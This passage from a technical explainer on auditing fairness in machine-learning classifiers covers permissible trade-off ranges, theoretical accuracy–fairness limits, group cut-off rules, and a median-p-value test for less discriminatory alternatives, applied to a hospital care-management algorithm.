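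The headline shares are supposed to combine all datasets and gaps, but only the one for adversarial training is close to the plain average. The log-sigmoid regularizer has a headline share of 0.33, although its detailed share is higher in nine of the 12 combinations. For reductions, the detailed results cover only Adult and COMPAS. The shares average 0.22 on COMPAS and range from 0.83 to 0.90 on Adult, yet the headline share is 0.21. The published tables do not explain these differences. They also do not break down the best-case rule's shares by dataset, so readers cannot check those shares in the same way.

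The ranking depends on the column. By the plain averages, reductions and the log-sigmoid regularizer do worst, although the figure for reductions comes from only two datasets. On those two datasets, the log-sigmoid regularizer averages 0.65 and adversarial training 0.38. KDE-fair and the separate networks do best in all three columns, followed by the linear regularizer.

### The same method on different datasets

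An average also hides how much a method's results vary. These are the detailed shares for the demographic parity gap:

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Randomized threshold optimizer | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid regularizer | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reductions | 0.17 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Linear regularizer | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
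| KDE-fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Separate | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |

Every adversarially trained model was above the range on Adult, but none was above it on COMPAS, where 15% were below it. A researcher who tested the method on only one of these datasets could have concluded that it was useless or excellent, depending on which one they used.

The audit is more lenient on COMPAS partly because COMPAS has so few calibration records. In the earlier example with 300 people per group, about the same total as COMPAS, the gap was uncertain by 0.08 in either direction. Adult has eight times as many calibration records, which cuts the margins by nearly two thirds. But sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because 75% of the log-sigmoid models were above the range on COMPAS and none were on CelebA, which has the most calibration data.

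The results depend on which gap is measured, too. On Jigsaw, the share for adversarial training falls from 0.91 for demographic parity to zero for equal opportunity and equalized odds. The method differs between these tests as well. For demographic parity, the second network receives only the classifier's score, while for the other two gaps it also receives the true outcome.

### What a flagged share measures

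The shares also depend on which settings Taufiq and colleagues tried, even though a developer needs only one good setting. They spread the weights for the regularizers evenly between 0 and 10, so about 90% of those models had a weight above 1. For reductions, they spread the fairness limits evenly between 0 and 1. If an ordinary classifier already has a gap of 0.20, four fifths of those limits require no change.

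They also don't mention tuning the learning rate or batch size when describing the competing methods. When Ganesh and colleagues tuned such settings, most of the ranking among the methods in their benchmark disappeared. Some of the flags may therefore reflect poor tuning rather than a weakness in the method.

The three regularizers are easier to compare fairly because they differ mainly in the function they apply to each score. Yao and colleagues' work, described earlier, suggests that functions that lack an upper or lower limit approximate the real gap less well. The results fit this. The raw score, which has no limits, and the log-sigmoid, which has no lower limit, both produced more flagged models than the sigmoid. However, the reference model also uses the sigmoid, so networks trained with the same loss would tend to be close to its curve even if another loss were better.

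The linear and log-sigmoid penalties may also have a problem, because the paper's formulas for them lack the absolute value that appears in the sigmoid version. If the researchers trained with the formulas as printed, a high weight would reward a model for reversing the disparity instead of removing it. The printed formulas may just be shorthand, and readers can check them against the researchers' published code.

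Even a method with a sound loss can produce many flagged models. On Jigsaw, 53% of the separate networks were above the range for equal opportunity, although they use the same loss as the reference model. Taufiq and colleagues note that the competing methods' results on Jigsaw scatter widely at high accuracies, while the reference model's curve is smooth, so some of the flags on Jigsaw may come from unstable training.

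### Did the ranges hold up?

If the lower end of a range is right, almost no model should fall below it. The detailed results cover 78 combinations of method, dataset and gap. No model fell below the range in 65 of them, and at most 15% of models did in each of the other 13. This is reassuring, though the results cover only these seven methods.

On Adult, the lower end of the range needed its adjustment under demographic parity as well as under equalized odds. With bootstrap intervals, 33% of the linear regularizer's results for demographic parity fell below the unadjusted range, as did 25% of the separate networks' and 10% of KDE-fair's. No results fell below the adjusted range.

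The results for the linear regularizer and KDE-fair are more convincing than those for the separate networks, because the separate networks are trained with the same loss as the networks used for the adjustment.

Two other figures are hard to reconcile. With Bernstein intervals, which are usually wider than bootstrap intervals, 13% of the linear regularizer's results on Adult were still below the range for demographic parity. Across all experiments, the headline result is that 1% of linear models fall below the range, but 8% are reported to remain below it in the model's worst case. The worst-case test is stricter, so it could not give a higher share if both tests used the same ranges.

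The ranges were also reliable on the artificial data described earlier, where the researchers knew the true curve. They measured the optimality gap as a fraction of the smallest achievable violation and took the largest value over weights from 0 to 5. This value shrank for all three fairness gaps as they added training data.

### When group membership is mostly unknown

All the ranges so far require the auditor to know everyone's group. Taufiq and colleagues also tested a version for auditors who know the group of only a few people. They used 50 calibration records with known groups, plus 2,500 without for Adult and CelebA and 2,000 without for COMPAS. A second model predicted the missing groups.

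Treating the predictions as correct gave unreliable ranges. When the second model's accuracy was below 90%, the ranges missed parts of the measured curves for both the reference model and the separate networks. At 90% accuracy, the ranges contained most of the results.

The researchers correct for this in two steps. They first use the large set of records to compute a confidence interval for the gap between predicted groups. They then use the 50 complete records to compute an interval for the difference between the true gap and the gap between predicted groups. Adding the two intervals gives an interval for the true gap. If each has 95% confidence, the combined interval has at least 90% confidence.

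The correction works best when the predictions are mostly right, because the difference is then small and varies little from sample to sample. In the experiments, the corrected ranges were wider but contained the measured curves. The weak point is the interval from the 50 complete records. The smaller group has at most 25 people in that sample, and the bootstrap used to compute the interval has no coverage guarantee at that size.

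### How much training time the method saves

The roughly 13-fold reduction in training time calculated earlier for the method of Taufiq and colleagues matters more for larger models. On Jigsaw, training 40 separate networks takes about 207 hours, while training the reference model and its two additional networks takes 16. On Adult, the 40 networks take under three hours and the reference model with its two additional networks takes 12 minutes, so an auditor could easily train all 40. These times are for a single fairness gap. Each gap has its own training loss, so an auditor who wants all three needs three reference models.

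The time advantage over post-processing is much smaller. On Jigsaw, training one base classifier and adjusting it 40 times with the randomized threshold optimizer takes about 25 hours. Drawing a curve this way would also take little compute, although many of the optimizer's results were above the range.

### Evidence from other researchers

The 2024 experiments used small models and much-used benchmarks. They used logistic regression for Adult and COMPAS, a network with two convolutional layers (which detect patterns in images) for CelebA, and a simple classifier on top of BERT, a 2018 language model, for Jigsaw. Bigger networks might change the trade-off curve and the ranking of methods.

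Other work also found that many methods fall short. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) introduced a different way to estimate the achievable trade-off and applied it to fair representation learning, which tries to remove group information from the features a classifier uses. It also examined representations from more than 1,000 pre-trained models. Most current approaches were far from the estimated trade-off. Sharma and colleagues found that reductions fell short of the best possible result on Adult, but they measured the shortfall from a theoretical limit.

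Some evidence also supports training one adjustable model. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains a family of networks together and lets the user choose the balance between accuracy and fairness after training. On most datasets, especially CelebA, its trade-off curve was smoother than the one from models trained at fixed settings. A smooth curve is easier for an auditor to read, but it can still be well above the true trade-off curve.

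The most direct challenge comes from Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They retrained the reference model with larger networks on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and UTKFace, a collection of photographs labelled with age, and compared it with four other methods on demographic parity. Their main score is the hypervolume, the area of the accuracy–fairness chart that a method's results beat, so a larger score is better. The reference model had the lowest average on all four datasets:

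| Dataset | Reference model | Range of the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| UTKFace | 0.75 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.65 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 0.64 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

This is not an exact replication. Sakata and Fukuchi used a different classification loss, and their CelebA task was to predict whether a person is labelled attractive, not whether the person is smiling. They were also testing their own method, which scored highest on CelebA and Adult. They chose the versions of that method and of one competitor by hypervolume on validation data, but chose the reference model by validation loss because computing its hypervolume after every pass would have required much more computation. This gave the two methods an advantage. EPO, which trains a separate network for each balance between accuracy and fairness, did not have this advantage but still beat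 the reference model on every dataset.

The reference model may have been too small. Sakata and Fukuchi point out that in Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's experiments, a single adjustable network had to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones, but they don't mention any extra width when they describe the reference model.

They did not compute any permissible ranges. Their results do not overturn the flags from 2024, since a flag is valid even if the reference model is poor. But if the reference model was as weak in 2024, the audits probably missed some suboptimal models, and the lower ends of the ranges depended heavily on whether two additional networks happened to reveal the shortfall.

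## Which best case should a method be compared with?

The trade-off curve sets a low standard when the model class or training is poor, as the reference model's poor results in Sakata and Fukuchi's tests suggest. The alternative is a theoretical limit, the smallest fairness violation that any decision rule could achieve at a given accuracy if its designer knew the whole population's distribution. This limit doesn't depend on the choice of network, but there may be no way to build a classifier that reaches it.

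### One cut-off per group

Suppose a bank knew each applicant's true probability of repaying, given everything on the application form. It would make the fewest mistakes by approving everyone whose probability is at least 50%. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes-optimal classifier. It still makes mistakes, because out of ten people with a 70% chance of repaying, about three will default.

Sharma and colleagues start from earlier proofs that the best fair classifier uses the same probabilities and only moves the cut-off, by a different amount for each group. For demographic parity, the bank approves a person with features $x$ in group $a$ when

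$$\eta(x,a) \geq \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2a-1)\lambda}{2\pi_a}$$

$\eta(x,a)$ is the person's probability of repaying, $\pi_a$ is group $a$'s share of the population and $\lambda$ is the fairness weight. The factor $2a-1$ is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. If group 1 has the higher approval rate, $\lambda$ is positive, which raises group 1's cut-off and lowers group 0's.

If group 1 makes up 40% of applicants and the weight is 0.08, the cut-offs are

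$$0.5 + \frac{0.08}{2 \times 0.4} = 0.60 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 - \frac{0.08}{2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.43$$

The formula comes from weighing mistakes against fairness for each applicant. Take someone in group 1 with a 55% chance of repaying. Approving this person lowers the chance of a mistake by 0.10, from 0.55 to 0.45, but adds 0.08/0.4 = 0.20 to the fairness penalty, so the bank refuses. For someone in group 0 with a 45% chance, approval raises the chance of a mistake by 0.10 but lowers the penalty by 0.08/0.6 ≈ 0.13, so the bank approves. The cut-offs are the points where the two effects balance.

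The bank changes its decisions only for people whose outcome probabilities are close to 0.5, so it can improve fairness with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, a gap of 0.25, and its accuracy is 0.7125. Cut-offs of 0.60 for group 1 and 0.43 for group 0 reduce the gap to 0.04 and the accuracy to 0.704. A weight of 0.096 moves the cut-offs to 0.62 and 0.42, which closes the gap at an accuracy of 0.7005.

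### Estimating the limit from probabilities

These calculations use each person's probability and group but none of the features. Sharma and colleagues turn them into an estimator. For a person whose probability is $c$, approval adds $1-c$ expected mistakes and refusal adds $c$. Averaging these over everyone gives the error rate. Comparing the share of each group above its cut-off gives the gap. The cut-offs depend on each group's share of the population, which Sharma and colleagues estimate from separate data.

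To trace the limit, the algorithm searches weights between zero and the larger group's share of the population. At the top of that range, with a weight of 0.6, the bank in the example would approve everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range until the gap is close to zero, and records the error and gap at each step.

They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. The proofs require exact probabilities and known groups, and each group must include some people with a probability above 0.5. The probabilities must also be spread smoothly, because if many people had the same probability, a tiny error in the cut-off could change the decisions for all of them.

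Cut-offs are much harder to estimate for small groups. With a weight of 0.08, their bound requires about 5,500 records to place the cut-off for a group with a 40% share within 0.01 of its true value, with 95% confidence, and about 1.4 million for a group with a 10% share. These are worst-case figures, and fewer records would often be enough.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody observes true probabilities, since each applicant either repays or defaults. Sharma and colleagues therefore used three substitutes:

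- They generated artificial data with 100 features, for which they could calculate the probabilities exactly.
- They used CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that some 50 people each labelled, and took the share of people who chose a label as its probability. They treated one division of the pictures, such as animals and artefacts, as the outcome and another as the group.
- For Adult, they used the outputs of a logistic regression.

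Sharma and colleagues averaged five runs and compared their estimate with four other methods. The estimate had lower error at each level of unfairness than reductions, OxonFair (which tunes the cut-offs of a trained model) and Fairret (which adds a smooth penalty during training), and it varied least between runs. Only MIFPO, which calculates a demographic parity trade-off, generally gave a lower curve. They explain that MIFPO optimises a substitute objective and gives a bound that may not be reachable. This is plausible because both methods started from the same probabilities.

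The result on Adult is harder to interpret because the guarantees don't cover noisy probabilities. The estimator never compares its probabilities with real outcomes, so an overconfident model makes the limit look too good. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to people who repay 80% of the time, the estimator counts one mistake in ten when there will be two. An uninformative model makes the limit look too poor. If it gave every applicant their group's average repayment rate, its probabilities would be right on average, but a classifier that made better use of the features could easily beat the estimated limit.

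The estimate on Adult had lower error than the methods it was meant to bound, but an overconfident logistic regression could produce the same pattern. An auditor should first compare the probabilities with held-out outcomes, for instance by checking whether about 70% of the people with a score near 0.7 repaid. This comparison detects overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to use relevant information.

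CIFAR-10H has a milder version of the problem. If 50 people label a picture that is equally likely to get either of two labels, the measured share for each label usually differs from 0.5 by several percentage points. The estimate is then about 44 expected mistakes per 100 such pictures, when the true number is 50.

### When the best rule refuses the safest applicants

Wilms and Heitz prove a more general result. They let the decision-maker value each kind of outcome differently, since a default can cost a bank more than a missed loan, and they measure fairness by how much decisions help or harm each group. The best rules still apply cut-offs to each group's probabilities, but some are upper cut-offs, which favour people with lower probabilities.

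This can happen when the fairness criterion compares repayment rates among approved applicants. If 90% of approved applicants repay in group 1 and 80% in group 0, the bank can narrow the gap by refusing the safest applicants in group 1. Most people would find that perverse, and critics call it cherry-picking. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the optimal rules use ordinary lower cut-offs, which refuse the riskiest applicants.

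Wilms and Heitz also show that finding the limit requires only the distribution of probabilities in each group, not a correct probability for each person. An auditor might therefore know that a gap of 0.05 is possible without knowing which applicants to approve to achieve it.

### Is the data or the model to blame?

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) use a theoretical limit to separate two sources of unfairness. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data, and they measure it by the best accuracy any classifier could reach under a given fairness constraint. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made in building the model, and they measure it by how far the actual classifier falls short of that accuracy.

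The best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness can be calculated without searching through classifiers. With two groups and two outcomes, accuracy and all the usual fairness gaps depend only on each group's true positive and false positive rates. The hard part is working out which combinations of rates a classifier could produce from the available features.

Their algorithm starts with every combination allowed and picks the most accurate one that meets the fairness constraint. It then checks whether the features could support that combination. If they couldn't, it adds a restriction that rules the combination out and picks again. The answer approaches the true limit from above, so no classifier can beat it if estimation errors are small. Stopping early gives a limit that is too optimistic.

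After a single pass, the algorithm gave an accuracy close to 1 at every fairness level. This explains a problem with FACT, a diagnostic tool that Kim, Chen and Talwalkar introduced in 2020. One of FACT's frontiers allows every combination of rates, including those that no classifier could achieve with the available features. If the features were random noise, every classifier would treat repayers and defaulters alike, but this frontier would show perfect accuracy as achievable. Taufiq and colleagues also found that FACT's frontiers were unachievable on the Adult dataset.

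Wang and colleagues found that, with 20 passes, two mitigation methods came very close to the limit on Adult and COMPAS. One was reductions, although more than 80% of the reductions models that Taufiq and colleagues tested on Adult were above the permissible range. The two experiments tested different things. Wang and colleagues started from a classifier close to the Bayes-optimal one, and trained and evaluated the methods on the same records, as if the dataset were the whole population. Their result shows that reductions can get close to the limit when it doesn't have to generalise to new people. Taufiq and colleagues used simpler models, measured them on held-out people and included many settings that barely constrained fairness.

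A limit inherent in the data may also come from how the data were recorded rather than from the world. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly erased feature values for women in Adult and for African American defendants in COMPAS, and replaced each with that feature's most common value. They erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the values for these groups and always 10% for the others. The best achievable accuracy fell as they erased more, because fairness required similar performance on a group whose outcomes had become harder to predict. A bank in this position could do more by collecting better records than by changing its algorithm, although an auditor who looked only at the limit might conclude that nothing could be done.

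### Adjusting one strong model

A developer can approximate the optimal rule by training the most accurate model available, treating its scores as probabilities and choosing a cut-off for each group. Every point on the resulting curve is a classifier the developer could use, at least where the law allows group cut-offs. The curve comes close to the theoretical limit if the scores are accurate and capture nearly all the information in the features about the outcome, but a weak model makes the curve too lenient a standard for judging other methods.

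A best case built by adjusting a trained classifier is also too lenient if the adjustment is clumsy. FACT's second frontier randomly reverses some of the classifier's decisions in each group. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that, under a standard assumption about the classifier's scores, combining random reversals with adjusted cut-offs gives better accuracy than reversals alone at the same equalized odds gap. In their experiments on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, several mitigation methods beat FACT's second frontier, so it cannot be the best case.

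Reversing decisions at random loses more accuracy than necessary because it affects strong and weak applicants alike. In the invented population with evenly spread probabilities, the bank could close its gap of 0.25 by refusing a random 40% of the people it had approved in group 1. That would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for moving the cut-offs.

Chai and colleagues propose a different frontier for a given network architecture. They look for the best true positive and true negative rates in each group, subject to two caps on accuracy. Overall accuracy cannot exceed that of a network trained without fairness constraints. Accuracy within a group cannot exceed that of the better of two networks, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone. For equalized odds, this frontier was almost flat, which they take as evidence that equalized odds need not reduce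 accuracy.

However, the caps alone can make the frontier flat. The bank in the opening table classified 86% of group 0 and 85% of group 1 correctly. If those are the caps, a true positive rate of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.17 in both groups would remove the equalized odds gap without reducing accuracy. But nothing shows that a network could produce those rates. In group 0, the bank would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.17 while its true positive rate fell by only three percentage points. A frontier for one architecture can therefore be as unreachable as a theoretical limit. It can also be too low, because the caps assume that mitigation never improves accuracy on new data.

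### Distance from a trained estimate

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* distinguishes two limits and estimates both with a method called U-FaTE. The label-space trade-off is the best result for a classifier that is given everyone's true outcome and group. This limit is almost useless for equal opportunity and equalized odds, because a perfect classifier has no gap between groups on either measure. The data-space trade-off is the best result for a classifier that has to learn from the available features, such as the pixels of a photograph.

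U-FaTE estimates the data-space trade-off by training a network to produce an internal summary of each record that depends strongly on the outcome and weakly on the group. A second network then predicts the outcome from the summary. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the task was to predict sex while keeping differences between seven racial groups small. U-FaTE's network reached 96.2% accuracy with an equal opportunity gap of 0.003. Three competing methods reached between 91.0% and 93.4% accuracy, with gaps between 0.013 and 0.017.

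Although the estimate comes from a trained network, it may not be attainable on new people, because the researchers used all the records without setting aside test data. They did this deliberately to exclude any loss from generalising. The estimate could also be too lenient, because U-FaTE isn't guaranteed to find the optimum and the researchers consider its estimates probably suboptimal.

They then compared the estimate with more than 900 image models trained on labelled pictures and more than 100 that match pictures to text and were not trained for the task. On the CelebA task of recognising high cheekbones, the text-matching models were very far from the estimate. The best models trained on labelled pictures reached it only at its unfair end, with equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps above 0.11 and demographic parity gaps above 0.20.

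The researchers tested the models without any mitigation, so these distances show how much unfairness a developer might end up with by choosing an accurate model and doing nothing else. They provide little evidence about mitigation methods.

On FairFace, a few models did better than the estimated data-space trade-off. The paper suggests that they benefited from extra training data, which is possible, since some were trained on very large image collections. But an estimate that was too lenient would produce the same result, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

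### If the classifier may not use group membership

The bank can use the group cut-offs in Sharma and colleagues' formula only if it knows each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Many banks don't record race, and using different cut-offs for men and women may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. Wang and colleagues designed their limit to work also for classifiers that don't take the group as an input.

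Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derive the best rule for this situation. They start with the most accurate classifier and reverse the decisions that improve fairness most for each unit of accuracy lost. For demographic parity, they rank people by a bias score:

$$s(x) = \frac{2\hat{Y}-1}{2P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid x)-1}\left[\frac{P(A=0 \mid x)}{P(A=0)} - \frac{P(A=1 \mid x)}{P(A=1)}\right]$$

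Here $\hat{Y}$ is the original decision. The bracket measures how strongly the person's features point to one group, and the denominator in front of it measures how confident the classifier is. The rule reverses a decision when the score passes a threshold, so it is more likely to reverse uncertain decisions and decisions about people whose group is easy to guess. If the features reveal everyone's group, the rule becomes a separate cut-off for each group. If they reveal nothing about group, the bracket is zero and no reversal helps.

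In practice, the developer trains another model to predict group membership and sets the threshold on validation data with known groups. The classifier then doesn't need anyone's recorded group when it makes decisions. A court may or may not see much difference between using a recorded group and using a predicted one.

Losing access to group membership can greatly reduce the accuracy a bank can achieve while closing the gap. Suppose the bank in the invented population sees only each applicant's probability of repaying. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the probability gives no information about group, because both groups are spread evenly over that range. Above 0.8 everyone is in group 1, and below 0.2 everyone is in group 0. The most accurate way to close the gap is then to refuse everyone with a probability between 0.80 and 0.98 and approve everyone between 0.18 and 0.20. Accuracy falls to 0.633, compared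 with 0.7005 for group cut-offs, and the bank turns away many of its safest applicants because their scores show that they are in group 1. Real application forms usually contain more information about group, so the loss would usually be smaller.

### One model, several verdicts

This table shows the smallest demographic parity gap for the same invented population under four standards. The random reversals start from the most accurate classifier.

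| Accuracy threshold | One cut-off for everyone | Random reversals by group | Any rule that cannot use group | Any rule that can use group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

A bank that approves everyone with a probability of at least 0.60 has an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.25. With a single cut-off, it could not reduce the gap without losing accuracy. At the same accuracy, it could reduce the gap by 0.05 with another kind of rule that does not use group membership, and eliminate it with a rule that does.

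The opposite error is just as easy to make. A model that uses group cut-offs and has an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.10 would look excellent compared with random reversals, even though it could have had no gap.

The right comparison depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer passed over a usable model needs a standard made of real classifiers under the same restrictions, such as the upper end of the permissible range. If the bank cannot use group membership, the reference model shouldn't either. A researcher deciding whether better methods are worth pursuing should use the theoretical limit instead, because a large gap suggests room for improvement even if no existing model does better. The gap could also come from a poor estimate of the limit, so the researcher should first check the probabilities used to calculate it.

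A theoretical limit could also replace the guess at the optimality gap, which is the weakest part of the permissible range. No model class can beat the limit for all rules that use the same information, so a reliable estimate of that limit is a lower bound on the trade-off curve. If the reference model shows that a fairness gap of at most 0.17 is achievable and the limit shows that no rule can get below 0.12, an audited model with a gap of 0.13 at the same accuracy is at most 0.01 from the best possible. But the limit has to be trustworthy and reasonably high. A limit of zero, as in the table's last column at an accuracy of 0.70, doesn't show how close a model class can get to zero.

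## Can an auditor test directly for a better model?

An auditor can show that a better model exists without estimating the trade-off curve. The auditor only needs to find one classifier that is both more accurate and fairer than the deployed one on data not used in the search. Auerbach and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test designed for the last stage of a US disparate impact case, where the question is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

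### Improvement by stated margins

The auditor begins by deciding how much better the rival has to be. Let $h_0$ be the current classifier, $h_1$ the rival, $\mathrm{acc}_g$ the accuracy in group $g$ and $\Phi$ the fairness violation. The rival improves on the current classifier by the margins $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_f$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_0(h_1)}{\mathrm{acc}_0(h_0)} > 1+d_0, \quad \frac{\mathrm{acc}_1(h_1)}{\mathrm{acc}_1(h_0)} > 1+d_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\Phi(h_1)}{\Phi(h_0)} < 1-d_f$$

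The invented bank introduced at the start correctly classifies 86% of group 0 and 85% of group 1, with a demographic parity gap of 0.33. With relative margins of 0.02 for each accuracy and 0.5 for fairness, a rival model would need accuracies above 87.7% for group 0 and 86.7% for group 1, and a gap below 0.165.

With all three margins at zero, the rival only has to be better on every measure by some amount, however small. The accuracy margins can also be negative, which is often sensible. If the rival is exactly as accurate as the bank's classifier, no amount of data can confirm an improvement at a margin of zero, even if the rival has no gap at all. A margin of −0.01 avoids this problem by accepting a 1% relative loss of accuracy.

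"Accuracy" can mean almost anything the organisation values, such as profit per customer, as long as the auditor can calculate it as an average over people or a ratio of two averages. The auditor can also consider only certain rival models, such as those that never count a higher income against an applicant.

### The test, step by step

The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is that no classifier in the class improves on the current one by the chosen margins. The procedure has five steps:

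1. Split the records at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to find a candidate. Any search method will do, including a mitigation method or an ordinary regression.
3. Run both classifiers on the test part and calculate a p-value for each of the three comparisons. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the candidate if it did not really meet the margin. Keep the largest of the three.
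4. Repeat with new random splits.
5. Take the median of the p-values and reject the null hypothesis if it is below half the chosen significance level, which means below 0.025 for a 5% test.

The p-values come from the bootstrap. For accuracy in group $g$, the auditor calculates

$$\hat{T}_g = \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_g(h_1) - (1+d_g)\,\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_g(h_0)$$

on the test records, then resamples those records thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Both classifiers face the same people in every resample, so the comparison is paired and much of the sampling error cancels.

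The auditor can run each of the three comparisons at the full 5% level, without dividing the 5% among them as the bounds of the permissible range require. If the candidate is not a real improvement, it fails at least one of the three conditions. The test for that condition wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, so all three tests reject together at most 5% of the time.

The ordinary bootstrap can fail when a true gap is zero, because the gap is an absolute value. Auerbach and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the current classifier has a gap. Any candidate that isn't fair enough then has a gap above zero too, so the bootstrap works in the cases where the fairness comparison could produce a false finding. Their proof that the test detects real improvements in large samples doesn't cover candidates with almost no gap. In simulations of the fairness comparison, the chance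 of detecting a real improvement dipped slightly for these candidates when the test used 100 or 200 records, but not when it used 400.

### Why the median of several splits

A p-value from one split depends on which records land in the test set. An analyst who wants to find discrimination could reshuffle the records until a split gives the desired answer, then report only that one. If the splits were independent, five tries at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false finding, and 20 tries would give 64%. Splits of the same dataset overlap, which lowers these figures, but the analyst still has an incentive to reshuffle.

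The median p-value is much harder to manipulate. With seven splits, it falls below 0.025 only if at least four of the p-values do. If the splits are independent and there is no real improvement, the chance of that is about 1 in 78,000, so even 20 secret repetitions of the whole procedure would hardly ever succeed.

Auerbach and colleagues analyse the problem as a game in which a policymaker chooses the procedure and an analyst secretly repeats it as often as is worthwhile, then reports the most favourable result. They prove that the median rule leads to fewer false findings than a single split if it uses enough splits and if a second try at the single split would be worthwhile for the analyst. Seven splits are enough at the 5% level if the p-values are independent. They give no number for overlapping splits.

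The threshold is half the significance level because the splits may be closely related. Suppose no improvement exists. Each split then has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value below 0.025, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits have one. At least half of the splits can therefore have one at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed 2.5%. This holds however strongly the splits depend on one another, but the lower threshold makes the test cautious.

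Repeated splitting protects only against a lucky division of the records. If the whole dataset is unusual, most of its splits will be unusual in the same way. The game also doesn't cover an analyst who tries several search methods, margins and definitions of accuracy, then keeps whichever gives the preferred result. Choosing all of these, and the random seed for the splits, before looking at any results prevents this.

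### The hospital algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had made well known in 2019. A large academic hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. It gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile.

The data cover 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 described themselves as White and 5,582 as Black. Each patient's record has 149 variables on demographics, illnesses, past costs, test results and medication. Neither the hospital's algorithm nor the candidates used race.

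The accuracy measure was the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, calculated separately for each group. A higher average means the programme reached sicker people. The unfairness measure was the difference between the two groups' averages, so it can exceed 1, unlike the gaps used so far.

To find candidates, the researchers trained three kinds of model to predict the number of illnesses: a linear regression, a lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors) and a random forest (an average of many decision trees, here 300). Each candidate enrolled patients above the same percentile. They used seven splits, with half the patients in each part. The table averages the results over the seven test parts:

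| | Illnesses, enrolled Black patients | Illnesses, enrolled White patients | Gap | Median p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's algorithm | 6.54 | 5.13 | 1.41 | – |
| Linear regression | 7.53 | 7.25 | 0.29 | 0.0003 |
| Lasso | 7.49 | 7.27 | 0.26 | 0.0005 |
| Random forest | 7.60 | 7.35 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

All three median p-values are far below 0.025. Sampling error was still considerable because each test part contains only about 730 enrolled patients. The measured gap for the hospital's algorithm ranged from 1.19 to 1.61 across the splits.

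The researchers then raised the margins to find the largest improvement they could confirm statistically. With the random forest, they could confirm a 64% reduction in the gap with no loss of accuracy for either group. The average reduction was 82%, and the confirmed figure is lower because it allows for statistical uncertainty. They could confirm an accuracy gain of only 9% for both groups without widening the gap. The results for Black patients almost certainly set this limit, since their average gain was 16%, against 43% for White patients, and their sample was much smaller.

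Enrolment might change how many illnesses a patient has a year later, so the researchers repeated the test with illnesses in the year of enrolment. The results were similar.

None of the candidates had a fairness penalty. They were fairer because they predicted illness, whereas the hospital's algorithm predicted healthcare costs. The permissible range can easily miss this kind of improvement. If an auditor trained the reference model on costs and measured accuracy against costs, every model in the comparison would share the target that caused much of the disparity.

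The choice of target can also favour the hospital. The researchers repeated the test with accuracy measured by enrolled patients' healthcare costs, keeping the same fairness measure and candidates. This time they could not reject the null hypothesis. (Their text reverses this hypothesis at one point, but the chart's caption states it correctly.) The candidates had been trained to predict illness, so a search aimed at costs might have found a better model. But if a court accepted that the programme's legitimate purpose was to find expensive patients, this evidence would not show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

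### The law on less discriminatory alternatives

A disparate impact case has the three stages described earlier: the disparity, the organisation's justification for it, and the search for a less discriminatory alternative. The test is relevant only to the third stage. Its accuracy measure comes from the second, where the two sides argue about what the organisation legitimately needs.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, sets out these stages. To defend a practice, an employer has to show that it is job-related and meets a business need. A challenger can still win by demonstrating an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. A low p-value is therefore not enough, because the employer must have had an alternative to refuse. The test, however, trains a different candidate on each split and doesn't single one out. Auerbach and colleagues recommend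 rerunning the search on all the data to get a replacement, but that leaves no data to test it on.

Courts also disagree about whether the size of a disparity matters in addition to its statistical significance. According to a 2017 count cited by Auerbach and colleagues, six federal appeals circuits endorsed considering size in employment cases, three opposed it and three had no clear precedent. An analyst can address both views by reporting the result at margins of zero and at the largest margins the data support.

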